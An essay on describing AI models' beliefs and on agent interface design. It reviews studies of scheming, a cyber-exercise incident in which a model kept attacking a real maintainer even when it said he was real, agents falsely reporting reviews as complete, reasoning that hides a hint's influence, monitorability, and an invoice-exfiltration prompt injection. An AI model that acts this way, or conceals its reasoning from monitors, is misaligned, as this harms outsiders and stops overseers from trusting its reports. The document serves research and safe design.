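A language model learns to continue text written by people, who often say what they believe and want. Its output resembles theirs, so we naturally take the intentional stance toward the model, whatever is happening inside it. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then describe the character's beliefs and desires in ordinary words without claiming that the model itself has any.

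They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person normally chooses an object before answering the first question. A model can play just as smoothly without choosing anything. If you rerun its final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Assuming that the model has an object in mind therefore helps us predict its answers during an ordinary game, but not what happens when the final reply is rerun. The model resembles the city pedestrian who gets a destination only when the player starts to follow him.

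Shanahan and his co-authors don't find role play reassuring. If a model that can send messages plays a swindler, the victim loses real money.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise how researchers use words for mental states in experiments on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that the system's makers don't want. They compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers often relied on striking anecdotes and readily saw human abilities in their animals. Later analysis of a chimpanzee called Nim suggested that much of his signing copied his teachers or responded to their prompts. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the scheming research, including too few control conditions and no clear theory of what would count as scheming. Saying that a model "pretended" or "faked" something can also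 assume what the experiment should establish. They don't conclude that scheming can't happen, but they want better experiments.

Other philosophers think that language models may have real beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Ben Levinstein (2024) divide the question into whether a model represents the world internally and whether it has stable tendencies to act on those representations. They conclude that it does represent the world, after checking this against several philosophical theories of representation, but they consider the evidence about action inconclusive.

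*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. The researchers could read the board from the model's internal activity, although the model had seen only lists of moves. When they altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on that board. This is the same kind of evidence as the *F.E.A.R.* soldier's record of the blocked door, because in both cases a state inside the program stands for a fact and affects behaviour.

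Finding such a state in a large model is harder. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann (2023) examined programs meant to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it took a sentence to be true. These programs could do well on sentences like those used to develop them but fail when the same kind of sentence contained a "not". What they detected therefore didn't behave as a belief should. Levinstein and Herrmann took this as a problem with the measurements, and they also rejected quick arguments that language models can't have beliefs.

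The boldest defence, *Going Whole Hog* (2025), starts from everyday descriptions of what models do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Answering a question normally takes knowledge, knowledge involves belief, and acting involves intention, so the paper concludes that advanced language models have all three. It argues that their mistakes don't count against this, since people also make things up and reason badly.

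Starting from an everyday description is risky because it can be false, as when we say of a soldier in a game, "He called for reinforcements." Such a description is more plausible for a language model, which can discuss a request, change it and explain what it is for, while the soldier has only one line. But the model may still not do what it said, just as a game companion can agree to guard a door and then not guard it.

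The philosopher David Chalmers proposes a more cautious term in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He says that a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, whether or not it has the belief in the full sense. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he also asks researchers to aim for "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants that draws on its inner workings. Nobody could keep such a record for a large model when he wrote. Quasi-beliefs answer part of the worry about role play, because if a character's quasi-beliefs reliably predict what the model does, it matters much less to users whether the model is "only" playing. But they may not predict what it does when the situation changes.

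### Telling a model that its target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model took harmful actions against the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm but was still a serious incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

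Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". The natural explanation was that it believed they were simulated characters in the exercise. In its first statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, the institute said it was not yet certain how far the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". If that belief explained the attack, good evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it.

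In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the incident with simulated responses, so nothing the model did could reach the internet. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. They also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

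The added information changed Mythos 5's answers but not its behaviour. With about four additions, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers counted preparing, attempting or completing a further attack as continuing.

The researchers then kept the 16 additions and included a section telling the model not to attack. This instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays, though the three remaining attacks are worrying. The model was therefore able to use what was in the summary, but facts that made the attack wrong changed only what it said.

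In *F.E.A.R.*, the soldier chooses his route using a record that the door is impassable. If players could question him, a good designer would have him answer from the same record. Mythos 5's answers didn't match its actions. "It knows the maintainer is real" predicted the answers but not the actions, and "it believes the maintainer is simulated" fitted only the attack.

Mythos 5's answers weren't stable enough to safely say that it knew the maintainer was real and didn't care. A person like that would also give correct answers, go on attacking, and perhaps obey a direct order to stop. But when the researchers questioned the model after every turn of the replays with all 16 additions, it said more and more often as the task went on that the maintainer was simulated, although no evidence supported this. The faulty reasons it gave all favoured carrying on.

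On the role-play account, the model plays a careful adviser when someone questions it and a determined contestant when it returns to the exercise. This fits the results, but it would also have fitted many others. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training to behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they say they would need details of the training to find out.

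The wording of the question also mattered. Five other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. A researcher's conclusion about what several of the models believed would therefore have depended on which question they asked.

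The replay has a weakness that is hard to avoid. The environment really was simulated, so a model that noticed this could reasonably have carried on. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison because it so often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. They think the problem is small for Mythos 5, and its answers to direct questions partly support this. The experiment shows that the simple belief explanation makes bad predictions, but it shows less clearly what should replace it.

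### When two models behave alike

The institute's researchers also gave eight models 100 other simulated exercises to see how often they would attack someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of its runs. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 never did.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but that doesn't show that both "want to stay within the rules", just as a squad's behavior in one room doesn't show whether it wants to flank. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's was mostly about an attack being harmful or outside the exercise. If that reasoning reflects what stopped them, removing the obstacles would make GPT-5.5 more likely to attack and make little difference to Opus 5.5.

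Even Opus 5.5's restraint could mean that it avoids harming outsiders in general or that it does so only when it suspects a test. These explanations predict the same behaviour in this experiment but different behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's newer models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their own conduct was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the newer models' improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.

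These experiments answer some of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints. The researchers began with an anecdote, but then varied one thing at a time, repeated each condition and compared several models. Järviniemi and colleagues do use a mental description, "motivated reasoning", for Mythos 5's behaviour, but they tie it to faulty reasons they could count, all of which favour continuing the task.

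### When the words earn their use

Saying that a system "believes" or "wants" something is useful when it helps people predict behavior that they couldn't predict as easily from a simple rule. "AlphaGo wants to win" meets this condition because the alternative is a list of numbers that nobody can use to predict its moves. Describing Dennett's lectern this way doesn't help, since we already know that a lectern stays where it is, and a thermostat is about as easy to predict either way.

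Anyone who attributes a belief or goal to a system should be able to say what change would prove the attribution wrong. If anything important depends on the attribution, someone should have tried that change. The system must have a fair chance to find out about the change, like the mouse that gets repeated trials with the cheese in its new place. A player of *F.E.A.R.* doesn't need to go this far, because the game's designers decide where the crates are, but people who use an AI agent for real work can't count on conditions staying the same.

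A belief should show up in more than one kind of behaviour. If a model says a file is important, it should also avoid deleting the file, mention it when handing over the work, and stop treating it as important when told it is out of date. If the model does all this, people have good reason to say it believes the file matters, however philosophers define belief. If it only gives the right answer when asked, people should claim only that it answers correctly.

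It also helps to say whether the belief or goal belongs to the character a model is playing, the model in every role, or the product together with the company that keeps adjusting it. "The shopping assistant wants me to buy the expensive one" could be true of the assistant together with the company that trained it, even if it is false of the model. One test is whether the company would change the assistant if its recommendations stopped increasing sales.

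If nobody has made these checks, a narrower claim is safer. "When asked, Mythos 5 says that the maintainer is real" was true in most of the replays with enough added information. Unlike "Mythos 5 knows that he is real", it doesn't lead readers to expect that the model will leave him alone.

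## Does an AI agent's own account show what it is doing?

The soldiers' shouts in *F.E.A.R.* are clear and fit the moment, but the program chooses them only after it has decided what everyone will do. AI agents now also produce a lot of text about themselves. An agent repairing a program may show its reasoning as it works, status messages such as "Running the tests", and a final report. Only some of this text closely resembles the soldiers' shouts.

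### Reports and logs

The final report is the easiest to check, because the software that runs an agent usually logs every file it opens and every command it runs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers leniently counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

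Even so, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in about four-fifths of those runs. In just over half of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another quarter or so, it didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

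Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from recorded sessions of real work between developers and agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In one session, a user complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added some code and said that this "ensures tables exist". But every instruction began with a comment, and the agent's routine discarded any instruction that did, so the user got the same errors after restarting the program.

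That agent had changed the code, so its report exaggerated something true. Overstated success was also the most common fault among the claims that agents withdrew when users challenged them. A developer who believes a report like this one may ship a broken program, whereas a *F.E.A.R.* player loses nothing by believing a soldier's call for reinforcements, since more soldiers are waiting anyway.

Reports also leave a lot out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. That is not a fault in itself, since few people want to read about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent's work departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan. An agent that planned to read, edit and test, but never tested, might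 still describe its work as reading, editing and testing. The comparison is rough because it sorts all of an agent's actions into six broad types.

### Testing a stated reason

A log records what an agent did but not why. A faithful explanation names the factors that produced a decision, and researchers usually test for this by adding a factor themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it. A model that switches on 40 questions and mentions the hint on 10 of them scores 25%.

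*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, tested whether models that used a hint to answer a question mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and describes the six kinds of hint, which include the model's own earlier answer, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and information the model wasn't supposed to have. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

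These scores were poor, but models without special training in reasoning seem to have done worse. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, a paper from early 2025, found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models.

Young tested twelve open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which they mentioned the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. Three automatic methods for judging whether an answer mentioned a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same answers, so small differences between models in separate studies mean little.

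It also matters whether we read a model's reasoning or its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
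| Neither | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, then, someone who read only the answer would have missed a clue in the reasoning. But a word search is a crude way to find such clues, because the word "pattern" can appear without referring to the hint, and the reasoning can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and credit a hint that made no difference. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, counted both errors. They gave models a user's suggested answer and told them to end with a line naming whatever they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They judged that the suggestion had mattered if the model gave the suggested answer at most once, and that it hadn't if the model gave that answer three or four times.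 They left out cases where the model gave it twice.

Nine of the eleven leading models credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had mattered. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it hadn't mattered. GPT-5.5 distinguished between the two kinds of case better, at 55% and 23%.

Zhou and colleagues improved this through training. They took four smaller models' own responses, corrected the final line to match the removal test's result, and trained the models on the corrected responses. On a scale where guessing scores 0.50, the models' scores rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When the researchers instead trained a model to mention the influence in its reasoning, it learned to do so, but its final line still scored about the same as guessing.

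### Text that shapes the answer

The comparison with barks fails in one important way, because reasoning text can change a language model's answer. The model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. In *F.E.A.R.*, nothing a soldier shouted went back into the code that gave the orders.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why some reasoning has to appear in the text a model writes. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it writes something down. For longer calculations, the model has to use the text as working memory, much as most people need paper to multiply two long numbers. On easier tasks, the model may still write out its reasoning, but only from habit.

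*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this idea on eleven models by making the hints harder. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while a hard one made the model work out which answer it pointed to. For example, a hard hint might be the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to C.

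All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, and often didn't mention them. GPT-5.5 silently chose the hinted answer 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same answer without a hint. With hard hints, silent following fell close to chance for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many hard hints, but it nearly always showed its working.

This supports Korbak and colleagues, though the experiment can't show whether the models were unable to follow hard hints silently or just less willing to follow them once they had to spell them out. What counts as hard also depends on the model. Most of the models needed to write out a multiplication of large numbers, but Opus 4.8 almost never needed to. As models improve, they will presumably be able to do more without writing out their steps. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), recent progress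 of this kind already casts doubt on the future of monitoring.

More encouragingly, models often wrote out their working even when they didn't need to, but training can change this habit. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of one model, OLMo 3, from successive stages of its training. After it had learned from worked examples, it often found the right answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and said it was giving in. After the next stage, which trains a model towards preferred responses, it followed the hint less often. When it did follow the hint, though, it was more likely to rework its argument until it reached the hinted answer and then present this as its own insight, so reasoning written before an answer can still be an excuse for it. The share of cases in which the model concealed the hint's influence rose from 43% to 57%.

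### Is it thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that we should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer reasoning or thinking. DeepSeek-R1, for example, sometimes writes "aha" in the middle of a problem. In a person, that would mark a sudden change of mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues say the only change in the model by the next step is that "aha" is now in its input.

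Kambhampati and colleagues draw their most striking evidence from small models trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program had explored it, and the solution. The researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with the record from a different one. Models trained entirely on swapped records solved new mazes about as well as models trained on correct ones. Models did worse only when their training data mixed correct and swapped records. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the text may help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the text means.

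I think this shows that text can help a model without correctly describing how it reached the answer. It doesn't show that all reasoning text works this way. The maze models learned from a search program's records, whereas large models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. In the experiment with hard hints, the models that needed the text seem to have needed it to do the arithmetic.

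Other evidence suggests that the answer depends on the model and the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined whether each step in a model's reasoning was necessary for its answer. In several general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary, and the paper calls such reasoning "decorative". In Gemini 2.5 Pro, 54% of the steps were necessary on a set of maths problems. However, a step can be unnecessary for innocent reasons, for example because the model can easily work it out again.

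The two sides also partly have different uses of the text in mind. Kambhampati and colleagues are thinking of a user who wants to know whether an answer is right, and they say this user should check the answer itself. Korbak and colleagues are thinking of a monitor, usually another program, that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Models that cheat have written things like "Let's hack", which is a good reason to look more closely even if the text leaves out much of what happened. Innocent-looking text, such as a page of tidy algebra, is a much weaker reason to assume that nothing is wrong. Korbak and colleagues agree that such text is not strong evidence of safety when a model could misbehave without writing out its reasoning.

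Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers train a model's reasoning text purely to improve its answers, even if the text stopped being readable. Korbak and colleagues think this would remove a useful safeguard, and they ask developers to track how readable the reasoning remains.

People who want readable reasoning disagree on how to get it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning on whether a reader can follow it and whether it includes what matters, but advises developers not to train models on the scores, because a model might learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training for monitorability did help, including on tests of faithfulness, but concludes that nobody yet knows how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion.

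### What explanations do to people

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reading an AI's explanation helps people judge when the AI is right. They showed high-school graduates eight difficult science and maths problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

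| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. *Position*, which shares three authors with this study, goes further, citing it as evidence that people became more likely to accept wrong answers. The table doesn't support this for the full reasoning text, which seems to have helped a little, since people who saw it accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The results for the one-sided argument fit the conclusion better. Results look best for the arguments for and against, but each group made only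 about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a drop in acceptance from 54% to 47% could easily be chance.

In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how R1 had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning text. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument after R1 had answered, so, like a game character's bark, the explanation came after the decision.

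Explanations can also help people predict what a model will do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a slightly different one, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Their predictions were more accurate when they also saw the model's explanation. Two language models made such predictions too, and the weaker one gained about twice as much from the explanations as the stronger one, which could already predict fairly well without them. The explanations that people saw came from GPT-4, a much older model, so those from newer models might have a different effect.

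In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more accurate when the model's answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. People who saw an explanation but no sources answered correctly 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. Explanations from a model that is nearly always right would therefore improve people's accuracy overall but make the model's rare mistakes harder to catch. Explanations also tended to make people more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

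A brief explanation can be about as persuasive as a long one. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared the effects of showing people no reasoning, brief reasoning and extensive reasoning from an AI. In one part of the experiment, people had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning.

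Style may also affect people's confidence. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that features of a model's explanations, including sentence length and readability, helped account for changes in confidence. This is a statistical association for a whole group of features, so it doesn't show that readable writing alone makes people more confident.

Records of what an agent did may have a similar effect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors in an agent's work improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

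### What would it have shown otherwise?

If an agent would have displayed the same message had it acted for a different reason, we learn nothing from the message about why it acted.

Suppose a coding agent displays "Skipping the slow tests because this change affects only the documentation". It might instead have skipped them because they failed last time. To find out, a developer could run the task again with a change that affects the program itself. If the agent still skips the tests, the documentation wasn't the deciding factor. The developer could then restore the original change and remove the record of the earlier failure. If the agent now runs the tests, the failure affected its decision and the displayed reason was incomplete. Models don't always do the same thing twice, so each version needs several runs.

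The figures from Zhou and colleagues let us estimate how informative a model's statement is. Suppose a user's suggestion is equally likely to have changed the model's answer or not. If GPT-5.5 then credits the suggestion, the chance that it mattered rises to 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.23), or about 71%. If GPT-5 mini credits it, the chance rises only to 0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.65), or about 52%, even though its statement looks just as frank to the user.

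A message can pass this test even if the program chose it after the decision. The *F.E.A.R.* soldier's "I've got nowhere to go!" passes because he would have no reason to shout it if he knew of a better position. Similarly, "All tests passed" is a good status message if the software displays it only when the test program reports success. If the agent writes those words itself, they could appear whether or not it ran the tests.

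The test can rule out only the reasons someone thinks to try. A developer who never suspects that the earlier failure mattered won't remove it from the record, and the message about the documentation will still look sensible.

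## What should designers of AI agents take from games, and where is faking wrong?

Few users will run a task several times to check a reason the agent gave, so most depend on what its interface shows them. Game designers have long experience building such interfaces, and we can try their methods on a single agent that edits files and sends messages.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, but sending the file would break the user's one restriction.

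### Show what the agent has noticed

An agent that processes invoices should be as specific when it reports progress as the guard in *Splinter Cell: Blacklist* who mentions the light that went out. "Opened 14 of 16 invoices and a note from a vendor" is more useful than "Working on it".

A lot of work can go to waste without such signals. In *Designing Stronger AI Personalities*, the game developer Tanya Short (2017) recalls joining the team behind the online game *Age of Conan* after playing it almost to the highest level. She was stunned to learn that nearly every character had a detailed model of its needs and would look for safety, then food, then sleep, then company. As a player, she had assumed that soldiers slept in their tents because someone had scripted it. She concluded that players can fairly assume that anything they can't see isn't there.

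Users of an agent may assume the opposite, that it has done checks they can't see. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research prototype that browses the web, runs code and edits files, shows its user a running account of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use it. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six noticed. Another user believed the agent's report that it had put three items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

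The cart mistake suggests that the number on the display should come from the cart, not from the model's description of it. For guesses like the child's price, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried listing the agent's assumptions separately, and users praised this. *Plover* (2026) presents a similar interface that summarises what the agent thinks the user wants and shows whether it is planning, acting, paused or stuck. There is little evidence that this helps ordinary users. According to *Task-State Governance* (2026), *Plover*'s first author improved 23 of the 26 failed tasks in its evaluation by stepping in, but an expert who built the system is not a typical user.

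### Give enough warning to stop it

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that also telegraphs its actions. The agent first writes a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. Users often edited the plan to add their own preferences. While the agent works, the interface animates each click in the browser just before it happens, and the user can pause the agent or take over the mouse.

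In a separate test, a language model simulated a user who knew something about how to do each task. The agent's success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although it asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. Real users may be less patient and less well informed.

*Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) tested a more elaborate kind of plan with 16 developers. The system separates an agent's assumptions from its decisions and lets the developer challenge each one before any coding starts. Compared with the ordinary planning modes of two coding agents, it led developers to comment more on what the software should do and how to check it. They also felt more in control but spent longer reviewing.

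A warning has to last long enough for the user to act on it. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the evidence about an action typically took more than half a minute to approve or refuse it. If the invoice agent announced "Sending in 10 seconds", most of them would still be reading when it sent the email. A game has the same problem when an enemy's sword wind-up is shorter than the player's reaction time. If an email can't be recalled after it is sent, the agent should wait for the user's answer.

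The warning must also stay true, as an insect's announced attack does in *Into the Breach*. Hossain and colleagues provide a similar guarantee by tying the user's approval to one exact file and recipient, and checking again if either changes. A plan is a less reliable guide to what an agent will do. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs in which coding agents often departed from the plans they had been given.

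### Make costly actions look different

Permission prompts often have the same fault as two game attacks that begin with the same movement, because the same small box appears whether an agent is asking to read a folder or delete it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains.

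Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user could undo them. Scrolling a page never needs approval, and uploading a file always does. For anything in between, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Half of the twelve users thought approving an item for a shopping cart was unnecessary, but users wanted to approve payments and emails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, also recommends making it clearer which actions are reversible.

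This sorting would make the invoice agent stop before sending report.csv, but it wouldn't tell the user what was wrong with the file. Hossain and colleagues therefore compared four approval screens. They gave each screen to 20 volunteers, who each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
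| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool, file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

For the invoices, the last screen shows that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the user still has to compare it with the restriction. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from connecting the facts is uncertain, with a likely range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, each of the two fuller screens failed in 7 of 30 cases.

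### Admit limits and keep habits

An agent should say when it can't find a price, open a file or take back a message, like the *F.E.A.R.* soldier who shouts "I've got nowhere to go!" Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried a design that listed the task's requirements and left the unmet ones unticked. One user ranked it first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other designs gave an impression of confidence. Hossain and colleagues' monitor has a separate verdict for missing evidence, so "unknown" never appears as "safe".

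Consistency is harder to test in a short study. The invoice agent could have habits that make it as predictable as a cowardly Grunt in *Halo*, such as always saving the original before editing a file and showing a draft before sending it. Bridewell points out that when people do what they said they would, others can plan around them, and the same should be true of agents. Magentic-UI's users were annoyed when it accepted a change to the plan and then didn't follow it.

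Short warns that passive traits are hard for players to notice. Players may need years of game time to see that a chaste character is abstaining, so she suggests having the character recoil from temptation. A careful agent has the same problem, because nobody sees what it decides not to do. A line such as "Left the bank details out of the summary" makes its care visible, provided the software has checked that the details are missing.

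### Test with newcomers, and then with tired people

Bungie learned what players missed by watching people who had never played *Halo*. Designers could test the invoice agent in a similar way by pausing it just before it sends the email and asking newcomers what the auditor is about to receive. For half of the testers, report.csv would contain only totals, and for the other half, the raw rows. If both groups gave the same answer, the screen would have failed to show the difference, even if they said it was clear.

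Asking people whether they like the interface would miss this. Mozannar and colleagues report that three-quarters of Magentic-UI's twelve users found it easy to use, but apparently in the same sessions, ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer.

Even a better display can increase false confidence. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people recognised only 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The researchers then built a new interface around the list. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not clearly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, and the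 first designs were tested on different tasks.

An agent's signals also have to work after a user has seen hundreds of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, a test that ended after the first few prompts would have overstated how well the prompts work.

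### Signals that people stop reading

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do read when decisions are fewer and larger, though rejecting a plan may also just be the easiest way to ask for a change.

Approving plans can become routine too. Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed their agents' plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without scrutiny. One said that repeated confirmations had taught them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drift among reviewers of AI-written code in open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in early reviews to 36.8% in later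 ones, while they put less effort into comments. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Some people who stop approving each step still pay attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code let it act automatically more often but also interrupt it more often. They seem to watch the agent and step in instead of answering constant prompts.

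Anthropic's answer is to have a second program check each action and block the risky ones. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers refused only six commands that the program would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share only to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves. But the result supports what game designers learned long ago, that a signal works best when it is rare. The pirates in *Skin Deep* react to only the first of several explosions because players couldn't follow more.

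### What game designers can control

Bungie moved its fights to the distances at which the enemies looked best, and the designers of *Into the Breach* dropped weapons they couldn't explain. Designers of agents can set similar limits, but only to a small extent. Magentic-UI works inside a sealed-off part of the computer, and its owner can make it ask before visiting any website that isn't on a list. But each restriction makes an agent less useful, and other people control much of what it works with. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that could never have worked because of a network rule buried in another team's wiki.

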